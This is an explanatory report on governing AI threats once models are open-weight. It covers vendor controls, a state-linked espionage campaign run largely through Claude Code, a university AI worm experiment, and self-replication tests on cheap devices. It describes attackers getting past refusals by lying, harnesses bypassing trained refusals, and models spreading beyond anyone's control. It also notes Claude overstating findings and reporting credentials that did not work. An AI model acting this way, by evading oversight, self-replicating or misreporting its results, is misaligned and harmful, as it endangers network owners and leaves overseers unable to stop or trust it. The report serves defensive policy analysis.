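# Governing AI threats when no single company controls the model, the hardware or the equipment around it

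## Who supplies the model, the hardware and the harness

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and technical safeguards meant to limit the harm AI can do. Most of it was developed around a few large companies that train models and run them in data centres, so that users have to go through those companies. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a literature review, found that both regulations and technical safeguards assume this arrangement, often without saying so. But anyone can now download a capable model, run it at home and connect it to software that acts on its output, and the company that trained the model may never know.

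### Weights, inference and the harness

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What it can do depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. The weights are stored as a large file. Running the trained model to get output, called inference, takes far less equipment than training it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas Sokhansanj ran several smaller models on a MacBook Pro laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Larger models generally need graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do arithmetic on many numbers at once. Developers and hobbyists can also shrink a model by quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer digits. The model then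 fits in less memory but may lose some quality.

Suppose someone downloads a model to a laptop and wants to sort holiday photographs into folders by year. In a chat program, the person types the request and the model outputs text explaining how to do it, perhaps with a command that would do the sorting. Nothing happens to the photographs until the person runs that command. An agent program can load the same weights file. It passes the request to the model along with a list of actions the program can take, such as reading a folder or running a command. When the output contains a command, the program runs it, adds the result to the next input and repeats this until the photographs are sorted. If one of the commands is wrong, the photographs may be lost before anyone has read the command.

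The software around the model in the second case is called a harness. It usually consists of standing instructions, a set of tools, a memory of earlier steps and the loop that connects them. Whoever builds it decides how much the model's output can affect. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, gives the example of an agent that proposes to delete an article. The publishing system determines whether the agent has permission, whether an editor can undo the deletion and whether any record of it remains.

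### Who holds each layer

Developers choose how much access to give to their models. Some models can't be used by anyone outside the company. Others are available through chat applications, or through interfaces (APIs) that let other people's software send requests to the model. The most open option is to publish the weights for anyone to download. A model is called closed if the company keeps the weights and open-weight if they are public. "Open-weight" is a broader term than "open source" because it requires only the weights to be public, and most developers who publish them keep back the training code and the data.

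The table compares the usual closed service, where the company that supplies access (the vendor) runs the model, with an open-weight model that someone runs on their own.

| Layer | Arrangement | Who supplies it | Who can see its use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Closed service | The vendor, which keeps the weights | The vendor; each customer sees its own use | The vendor, for one account or for everyone |
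| Model | Self-run | The developer publishes it; a repository such as Hugging Face distributes it | The person running it | Nobody, once someone has a copy; a repository can only stop offering it |
| Hardware | Closed service | The vendor or a cloud company working with it | The vendor and, in part, the cloud company | The vendor or the cloud company |
| Hardware | Self-run | The user, or a company that rents out servers | The machine's owner | The machine's owner |
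| Harness | Closed service | The vendor or the customer | The vendor sees requests to the model; the customer sees the actions that follow | The vendor can cut off the model, but a harness the customer built stays with the customer |
| Harness | Self-run | The user, or a public software project | The person running it | Nobody, once someone has a copy |

In an intermediate arrangement, a company hosts another developer's open-weight model, as Groq does with Meta's Llama. The host can monitor the traffic and stop it, but a customer who objects can run the same weights elsewhere. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would quickly turn it into a self-run one, though *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

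People have ordinary reasons to prefer running the system themselves. Medical researchers have used local models to anonymise radiology reports without sending them to an outside company, and lawyers can keep privileged documents off other people's servers. Nobody can raise the price or discontinue the service. These users value the fact that no vendor can see their work or switch the model off, but this also protects people with bad intentions.

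### What vendor-side controls need

A vendor that hosts its model has many ways to control its use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring usage, setting rate limits, detecting anomalous activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds checking who the customer is and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Another control is refusal, the model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests.

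A model's refusals come from its weights, so a downloaded copy keeps them, but only as long as nobody alters it. In Sokhansanj's informal tests, the unmodified local models generally produced nothing when asked for violent content, but a variant of Alibaba's Qwen3 that someone had retrained to remove its safety constraints complied. Sokhansanj cites researchers who removed nearly all the safeguards from models of 70 billion parameters for under $200. Users can also find wordings that get round a closed model's refusals (jailbreaking), but they cannot alter the model itself.

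A vendor can enforce filters, rate limits and monitoring only on traffic that passes through it. A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights, and a well-meaning business may use it, but anyone else can leave it out. Monitoring also requires some history, because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests, according to *Covered Models*, a policy page from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. For its most capable models, Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default, even when customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Businesses with confidential data objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced safety monitoring systems that do not require the vendor to hold its customers' data. The requests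 must still run through the vendor's safety systems.

Bans and identity checks depend on accounts, which do not reliably identify the person using them. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In one of its more recent cases, criminals stole a customer's API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the vendor, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In the vendor's records, this activity would have appeared to come from the customer whose key was stolen.

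A vendor can update or recall a model only if it holds the working copy. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, so it went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, whose release the company could not have reversed.

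A developer that controls access to its model can withdraw it from all users, as Anthropic did after the US government ordered it on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was removing both models for everyone. Anthropic complied even though it disputed the grounds for the order, which it understood to be a narrow jailbreak. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. If the government had sent the same order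 to the developer of an open-weight model, copies that others had already downloaded would have kept running.

A usage policy needs a vendor that can enforce it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls such a policy "a document, not a control" once a model has been openly released. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that military users adopted the models anyway.

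### The Claude Code espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published that November, attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic supplied the model and, in Claude Code, part of the harness. The attackers had built their own framework around Claude Code, mostly from freely available security tools.

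Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the next stage at a few points, such as the move from examining a network to breaking into it, or the final choice of what data to take. There were perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary of the case. In one sequence the AI worked for between one and four hours, and the human operator for between two and ten minutes. The company based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which ran to thousands at the peak, often several in a second. The figure is the vendor's own, and it measures effort rather than importance. The remaining 10 to 20 per cent included the decisions to escalate. The operators also had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes overstated its findings or reported credentials that did not work.

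Claude's refusals did not prevent the campaign, because the operators got started by lying about who they were and what the work was for. Their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They also improved the classifiers, the automated filters that look for this kind of use. Each of these steps depended on Claude being a closed service, where requests pass through the vendor's systems and come from accounts the vendor can close.

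By then a handful of the intrusions had succeeded and the group had taken private data. There is evidence that it also handed lasting access to other teams, and closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network. The attackers also still had their own framework after the bans, and could in principle have connected it to another model. Anthropic cannot tell whether they did, because it sees only the use of Claude.

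*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that the method had spread beyond one group to every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that publicly available agent frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffolding. These attackers all used Claude, which is how Anthropic found them. The sample therefore omits anyone doing similar work with a downloaded model, and the size of that group is unknown.

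### Decentralised threats

If the group behind the 2025 campaign had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no request would have reached a vendor. The company that raised the alarm would have seen nothing, and there would have been no account to ban. The attack could still have been stopped, since the targets had their own defences and the police could have investigated.

A decentralised threat is a danger that arises from parts held by different parties, none of whom can stop it alone. The developer has published the model's weights and cannot recall them. The computer's owner may be the attacker or a victim who doesn't know what the machine is doing. The harness may come from a volunteer project whose members never meet its users. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues wrote of their experimental worm that "no single vendor controls the model, the hardware, or the harness" in *AI Agents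 Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). EU and US laws on advanced models place their main duties on developers, and it is unclear how much those duties can achieve once a developer no longer controls how its model is used.

Rules can at least govern what a developer does before publishing a model's weights: the training, the testing and the decision to release. MAIAM would have developers keep the weights of the most capable models closed, because after release nobody may be able to control what others build. Buytaert, who firmly favours open weights, accepts that if a published model greatly lowered the barrier to a catastrophe, nobody might have a real chance to intervene. But Buytaert would block a release only where doing so would reduce the danger and not simply move access to another country or channel. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that restriction on its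 own drives demand towards less transparent suppliers, so governments need checks on hardware and institutions as well as on models.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether people who cannot get one model can easily get another as good. If they can, a rule for a single developer achieves little beyond delay. If they cannot, the decision to publish matters a great deal, and so does when a regulator gets to examine it.

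## The Toronto worm experiment

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built one that uses an open-weight model to work out how to get into each machine. They wanted to test earlier assessments that small, free models were too weak for serious attacks. They ran the worm only on an isolated network and withheld the details needed to rebuild it. The experiment matters for governance because the worm, once running, does not depend on any AI company.

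### Why patches worked on earlier worms

A worm gets into a machine by exploiting a weakness, usually a mistake in the software. The programmer who writes a conventional worm chooses the weaknesses in advance and includes code to exploit them. A worm may be able to exploit several, but the list doesn't change as the worm spreads. When the maker of the faulty software issues a patch, or corrected version, every machine that installs it is safe from that attack. If enough machines install it, the worm runs out of machines to infect.

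The usual example is WannaCry, which struck more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017, locking people out of their machines and demanding a ransom. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that in England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts and led the health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. NHS Digital, the service's IT body, had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch. Every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems.

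That evening a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, activated a kill switch in WannaCry that stopped it from locking devices. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he writes that the switch stopped the ransomware but not the worm, which still turns up in internet traffic nine years later.

Defenders were dealing with self-spreading programs that they could not stop by patching well before anyone attached a language model to one. Hutchins describes Emotet, which spread through deceptive emails to its victims' contacts and did not depend on software flaws. It had infected 1.6 million systems by the time of its takedown in January 2021. Guan and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that patching a worm's fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt its spread.

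### Design of the experiment

For each new machine, the Toronto worm's model proposes a way in and the harness tries it, without relying on a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit. If the attempt fails, the model can propose something else, so a patch closes one route and leaves any others open. Some routes have no patch. Nicolas Papernot, the project's supervisor, gives the examples of a reused password and a badly configured database in an interview by the news agency AFP, eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026).

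The worm is designed to run its model on its victims' computers. When it captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker devices, such as cameras, send their requests to one of those machines. The attacker therefore pays nothing for each new infection.

Conventional worms also spread at almost no cost, but they can only repeat the same attack. Tailoring an attack to a particular machine used to take an expert's time, so attackers reserved it for valuable targets. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI-driven worm removes this trade-off. Papernot gives the example of a coffee shop's computer, which may be badly out of date but was never worth a human attacker's time. It could now be worth capturing as a base for attacking other targets.

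The team has not named the model, but says that its developer published it in 2025, that it fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that the team did not retrain it. Millions of GPUs like this have shipped over the past four years, though few ordinary office computers have one. Small models tend to lose track of long tasks and know less about computer security than the largest ones. The harness made up for much of this by supplying relevant information at each step, so the team wants testers to evaluate models together with their harnesses.

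The team built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on the lab's real ones. The machines included servers, workstations and smart devices, with various versions of Windows and Linux. The team gave each one at least one known weakness of a kind that real attackers use, either a documented software flaw or a fault such as a default password. The team did 15 runs, each starting with a single copy of the worm and lasting seven days without human input. Because the worm could alter its own code, the researchers checked the machines independently as well as reading its logs, and reported the results on which both records agreed.

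### Results

The table gives the averages over the 15 runs. The paper supplies the counts, and the percentages follow from them.

| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% | – |
| Took over the machine | 23.1 | 70% | 73.8% |
| Started a working copy there | 20.4 | 61.8% | 88% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network and replicated to 61.8 per cent of it. The replication figure is correct, since the worm replicated to 20.4 of the 33 machines. But it exploited 23.1 machines, which is 70 per cent of the network. The 73.8 per cent matches 23.1 out of 31.3, so it appears to be the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited. The difference is small, but news reports have repeated the higher number. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous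 AI worm that can reason and adapt* gives the figure as 73.8 per cent of the test network, and Goldman's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) gives it as nearly three-quarters of the machines. The Hacker News' *Researchers build self-replicating AI* (2026) correctly gives 62 per cent for replication.

The worm took over its target in 44 per cent of individual attempts. Two-thirds of the failures came from errors in the attack code the model had written. Usually it had chosen a suitable approach but got the details wrong. The worm still reached most of the network because copies on different machines kept retrying the same targets. In one run, a single copy led to 27 captured machines over five generations of copies. In *Import AI 467*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the success rate of a full attack, from finding the weakness to starting a new copy, at about 37 per cent. He considered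 this high enough to be concerning, but low enough for the worm to serve as a test of future open-weight models.

The team also set up three additional machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. They gave the worm access to published information about the flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, this information included instructions for exploiting them, which the worm could adapt instead of working everything out from a description. Still, a model's age offers little protection if its harness can supply newer knowledge. The worm did not discover any flaws itself, and Guan and colleagues point out that it didn't need to, because most real attacks rely on known weaknesses that nobody has fixed.

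The worm spread slowly compared with its predecessors, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. According to MalwareTech, the 2003 worm SQL Slammer doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. Guan and colleagues accept that the slower pace gives defenders more time to notice and respond, but expect that time to shrink as chips and models improve.

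An attacker's worm might also need more than five days. The design called for five machines with GPUs in each copy of the network, but the lab had only 30 GPUs for all its parallel runs, so in the main experiments every copy of the worm sent its requests to a shared pool of the lab's own processors. An attacker who began with one GPU might face a queue that the lab's worm did not. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the pool affected the worm's speed but maintain that it did not inflate the worm's overall success in spreading. Speed and success are hard to separate, however, because the runs were limited to seven days and a slower worm might have reached fewer machines in that time.

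Because the main runs used the shared pool, they also did not test whether the worm could set up its model on a captured machine. The team tested this separately, on machines with GPUs physically attached, and the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Each half of the design therefore has good evidence behind it. But none of the 15 week-long runs depended on captured processors alone, so the claim that the worm can sustain itself depends on combining the results of the two experiments.

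### Would it work on a defended network?

Guan and colleagues wanted to study whether the worm could adapt to varied machines, so they left out most of the obstacles it would normally face. Every machine was vulnerable, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or endpoint detection, which watches a computer for suspicious behaviour. The network was also flat, so every machine could reach every other. Many companies divide their networks into segments so that an intruder in one part cannot easily move to the next. Guan and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that "even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach". However, the test understated the danger in one respect, because the team deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

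Several outside experts doubt that the result carries over to an ordinary company. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, calls the worm a laboratory demonstration at best, tested on a network full of easy targets. He is not convinced it would work reliably even against minimal defences, and thinks basic monitoring could detect some of its activity. The low success rate of individual attempts supports his point about monitoring, because a worm that has to keep retrying gives a monitoring system many chances to notice it.

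Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, told Goldman that defenders could also look for the model itself. This kind of worm has to move large model files around a network, which produces unusual traffic. O'Reilly expects this advantage to shrink as models get smaller.

Trevor Horwitz, the security chief at TrustNet, told TechTarget that real networks are harder to spread through than a lab because they have inconsistent configurations and old systems. Those conditions may not favour the defender, though. Mike Wilkes, the security chief at Aikido Security, told the same publication that large companies should worry about old systems and unmanaged devices, because known vulnerabilities and weak passwords persist in them. Both recommend ordinary security measures over products sold as a defence against AI malware.

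Criminals might not bother with a worm like this. Marcus Hutchins, writing about AI-driven attacks in general, argues that most attackers choose the easiest method, and that buying a ready-made criminal service is easier than building something with a slow language model. He believes most attackers have not adopted generative AI. Anthropic found AI-run attacks among every class of attacker it investigated, but it investigated only Claude users, so both accounts could be right.

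Other experts were more alarmed. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos", the Anthropic model that had exposed large numbers of unknown software flaws. He said this was because a generic model with open weights had turned out to be good enough. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology told Live Science that patching cannot solve the problem, because the worm will find another hole. That claim goes further than the evidence. The worm used only known weaknesses, and every machine in the experiment had at least one, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an owner has fixed them all. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University told the same outlet that prompt patching, strong passwords and multifactor authentication still help. But a large organisation can rarely be sure it has found every weakness, and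 a worm that can try many of them will exploit the ones it has missed.

Guan and colleagues anticipated the objection about defences in their paper. They agree that they did not show that the worm could find scarce targets in a well-protected network or survive active monitoring, but they regard these as limits of the prototype, not of the threat. They claim to have shown that a single program can reason about its targets, copy itself and capture the computing power it needs. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such a worm is impossible, subject to the gap between the main runs and the GPU test. It does not answer Agee, who questions how well the worm would do against a company that was trying to stop it.

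In a later interview with AFP, Papernot argued that many connected devices have very poor security and that people fail to install fixes even when they are available. This happened in the NHS, whose organisations had received specific warnings weeks before WannaCry arrived in 2017. On this view, the worm could do damage by starting with the many machines that nobody maintains, without having to beat a well-run company's defences.

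The Toronto worm relied on known weaknesses and often failed to write working code to exploit them. Existing estimates of the possible damage assume a more advanced capability. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked experts to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. Under the assumption that this capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

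### What the worm means for vendor-side controls

The paper's main claim about governance is that vendor-side controls, even perfect ones, are "structurally irrelevant" to halting the worm. Such controls act only on requests that reach the vendor, and the worm sends its requests to a copy of the model on a captured machine. The vendor therefore has no requests to refuse and no account to close. Defenders also cannot stop the worm by finding one central computer, because each captured GPU can serve other copies of the worm.

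The reasoning is sound for the worm that the team built. To make the point, they deliberately kept it from using any commercial AI accounts or cloud computing it might have found on captured machines. A real attacker might use these, and if a worm also ran on hosted models, their vendors would have activity to detect and could then cut it off. The copies running on local models would keep running, so vendors might weaken such a worm but could not be sure of stopping it.

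Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so they are copied with it. The Toronto team did not alter its model, so any refusals were still present, but they did not prevent the worm from working. Guan and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls the machine and the software around a model can bypass the refusals.

Controls on use therefore fail once a worm like this is running, and anyone who wants to stop it has to act on the machines and networks it uses, which do have owners. A company can patch its own computers, divide up its network and disconnect captured machines without knowing which model the worm uses. The police can also look for whoever released it. Papernot stresses in the AFP interview that a human launches the worm, even though it then replicates without help. Building one still takes technical expertise, according to U of T Engineering's *U of T researchers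 demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, so fewer people could do it for now.

Developers still have influence, because they decide how to train and test a model and whether to publish it. The experiment gives a reason to think these decisions matter. The worm's main weakness was the faulty code its model wrote, and Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of those errors. If they are right, how well a future worm works will depend partly on which models its author can download. Papernot also wants developers to act before release. He told AFP that "We want to train models that are safer" and proposed an international body to standardise how developers train and contain them.

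Some limits of this influence are visible in the same results. The model lacked the ability to write correct code, which a developer would find hard to hold back because ordinary programmers want it too. Leaving knowledge about computer security out of the training data might achieve less than hoped, because the harness supplied much of what the model didn't know. A developer's decisions about its next model also don't affect the models already in circulation, including the one that ran the worm.

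In the university's account, Papernot expects the solutions to involve more open-source models of all sizes, along with greater transparency from the companies that make the most powerful ones. David Lie, a Toronto professor who gave the team feedback on its manuscript, argues in Mogensen's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (2026) that AI capable of finding and attacking weaknesses can also help to fix them. Releasing capable models gives these abilities to attackers as well as defenders, but a ban would leave some defenders without that help. The experts in GovAI's survey disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most.

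## AI models copying themselves onto cheap home devices

The Toronto worm's model needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few households own. But most homes contain several smaller computers, in televisions, cameras, routers and kitchen appliances, and hardly anyone maintains them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at how close AI models are to spreading across devices like these. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which investigates security problems with AI models. Their estimate, published on 12 October, is that small models may be months away from being able to do this. They expect such a model to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling over days, but to be hard to get rid of because it couldn't be shut off from any central point.

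### What Anthropic tested

A self-copying model has to find another device, gain control of it, get a model running there and then start again from the new device. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, explains that the researchers concentrated on getting the model running because other tests had already covered the break-in. Getting a model running is tricky even for hobbyists, since every combination of chip and operating system produces its own errors. Unlike a conventional worm, an AI-driven one can read the error messages and try something else.

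The researchers first checked whether cheap devices could run a useful model. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, the small computers that connect a television to streaming services. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that each cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. No single box could hold the model, a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (individual weights), so each ran a small part of it.

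The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take more than 20 minutes. The Toronto worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. If a target took 200 requests, each with a 500-token answer, the 15 boxes would need about three days just to write the answers. The researchers also set up the boxes themselves, and no AI broke into them or installed anything on them.

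In a second experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, had to get another small model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The nine included a small developer board, a Mac and a powerful gaming GPU, so not all of them resembled a TV box. The figure counts types of hardware, not attempts. On its first try at the setup task, the model succeeded 45 per cent of the time. The researchers then had the model leave notes after each attempt for the next one, and the success rate in later generations was between 61 and 84 per cent, without any change to the model's weights.

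The small model could also consult a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. According to 量子位, this did not help because the small model could not come up with useful questions. This is discouraging for governance, because a vendor would still have some control over a worm that needed advice from its closed model.

The third experiment was the only one in which an AI system completed the whole chain. The researchers built an isolated network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Some stronger models could also complete the chain. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

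However, GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device rather than copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, far too many for a TV box. Llama 3.1 8B has about a hundredth as many. The experiment therefore shows that a large model can direct the spread of a small one. A worm that ran entirely on home devices would need a small model that could also do the directing.

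The table separates the study's main claims by the evidence for them.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A 26-billion-parameter model can run on cheap TV boxes | 15 real boxes on one local network | The researchers installed the model |
| A 9-billion-parameter model can set up another model on unfamiliar hardware | Success on eight of nine hardware types | Breaking in and spreading further |
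| GLM-5.2 can complete the whole chain | Eight emulated devices, five trials | A real break-in, and a model small enough for the devices |
| A large botnet could run 133,000 copies of a model | A calculation from the size of an earlier botnet | Any test on captured devices |
| Small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 | A projection from past improvement | Any small model that has done it |

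The calculation uses Kimwolf, a botnet, or collection of captured devices that criminals control remotely. At its peak it had more than 2 million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers. Divided into groups of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of the model. 量子位 puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, equal to about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At the speed the researchers measured, the total would be nearer 52,000, so the higher figure must depend on another assumption. The 15 boxes in the experiment also shared a local network. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so most real groups would have to work together over the internet, which would probably slow them down.

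Even on the higher figure, two million captured devices would supply very little computing power by AI industry standards. They would be dangerous because it would be hard to find and clean them all.

A smaller model can run on a single device, but it is less capable. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It generated about 13 tokens a second, over 30 times as fast as Anthropic's 15 boxes. Saxton gave the model a list of three devices it was allowed to control, but it produced a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list. The 4-billion-parameter version would not fit alongside the software the computer normally runs.

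### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman measured how quickly small open-weight models had been improving and projected the trend forward. If it continues, models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026, and small models that carry their own weights from device to device "may be possible soon after". The end-of-2026 forecast covers only the simplified test, in which the devices were unprotected. Some news reports overstated it, including ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), which says small models might be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year.

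This simplification drew most of the criticism. In a post that Nolan quotes, Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had been told to spread and that the target machines required no login.

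The first two objections matter if the worry is an AI system that decides to escape, but much less if it is a criminal, who would also write software to launch the worm and instruct it to spread. The missing login is a more serious problem because it meant the test did not include a break-in. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this. As Saxton notes, they treat the results as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

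However, Synthient, a security company that tracked Kimwolf, reported in January 2026 that many of the TV boxes Kimwolf had captured were already open to this kind of unprotected access when sold. For the worst devices on the market, the test was therefore closer to reality than Kurtzer's criticism implies, but it was still very unlike an attack on a well-made television or phone.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a repeat of Anthropic's test with newer small models, so the forecast remains open with less than a month to run. The nearest evidence is in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), which describes a different kind of test. Models were asked to write a "genome", in effect the means of their own replication, and succeeded only if the genome replicated and its offspring replicated in turn. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of the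 seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

The researchers ran 18 models on their own computers, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and none succeeded. They had compressed these models to 4 bits per weight, which may have contributed to the failures, and several were from older generations. The results suggest that models of about the size Zhou and Freeman named are starting to gain the ability, but may lose it when compressed enough to run on a cheap device. They do not show whether the forecast is right, because writing a genome does not involve breaking into a device or setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware.

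### Palisade's replication tests

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published replication tests in May 2026. According to The Slop, a news site, each model had to find a flaw in a target machine, use it to break in, transfer the necessary files and start a working copy of a model there. The copy could then attack the next machine.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Neither model's weights are public, so both models had to install Alibaba's open-weight Qwen instead of themselves. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Claude can break in and install software, and is not evidence that it could copy its own weights out of Anthropic's data centres.

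Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts. This result matters more for decentralised threats than Claude's. One success in three may be enough for a worm that can keep trying, as the Toronto worm did.

This result does not necessarily contradict Zhou and Freeman's finding that models of this size could not complete the chain, because the two tests involved different tasks. In Palisade's test, a copy had to start on a machine that could run a 27-billion-parameter model, which needs several times the memory of one of Anthropic's TV boxes. In Anthropic's test, the worm had to get a model running on devices that imitated consumer electronics, and then continue across a whole network. Small models may be able to copy themselves between powerful computers some time before they can do so between household appliances.

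The pace of improvement may matter more than any one of these scores. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who points out that success on Palisade's test rose within 12 months from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. These models are closed, though, and small open-weight models may not improve at the same rate.

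Palisade had planted the flaws, so every target had a way in. Security tester Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. The Toronto and Anthropic experiments had the same limitation. How well all three sets of results apply outside the lab depends heavily on how many real machines are as easy to break into as the targets, and the companies that make and sell household devices largely determine how secure those devices are.

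### What EU and UK law requires of device makers

A TV box has a manufacturer, and usually an importer and a shop. Product security laws place duties on these businesses, and those duties apply whether an attacker uses an AI model or an ordinary program.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network, except products such as cars and medical devices that have their own rules. Under the Act, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks and may not sell it with known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. The product must have secure default settings and keep out unauthorised users, and it should offer attackers as few points of entry as possible. The manufacturer must also fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter.

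The UK's rules, made under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, are much narrower. Manufacturers of consumer devices may not use a shared default password such as "admin". They must tell people how to report a security problem and state how long the product will receive security updates. The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a very short one.

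| Duty | EU Cyber Resilience Act | UK product security law |
|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | Secure settings, access control and few points of entry, from 11 December 2027 | Passwords unique to each device or set by the user, since 29 April 2024 |
| Security updates | Free updates, normally for at least five years, from 11 December 2027 | A published end date for updates, with no minimum period, since 29 April 2024 |
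| Receiving reports of flaws | A contact point and a disclosure policy, from 11 December 2027 | A contact point and a timetable for replies, since 29 April 2024 |
| Telling the authorities about flaws under attack | A first warning within 24 hours, since 11 September 2026 | No equivalent duty |
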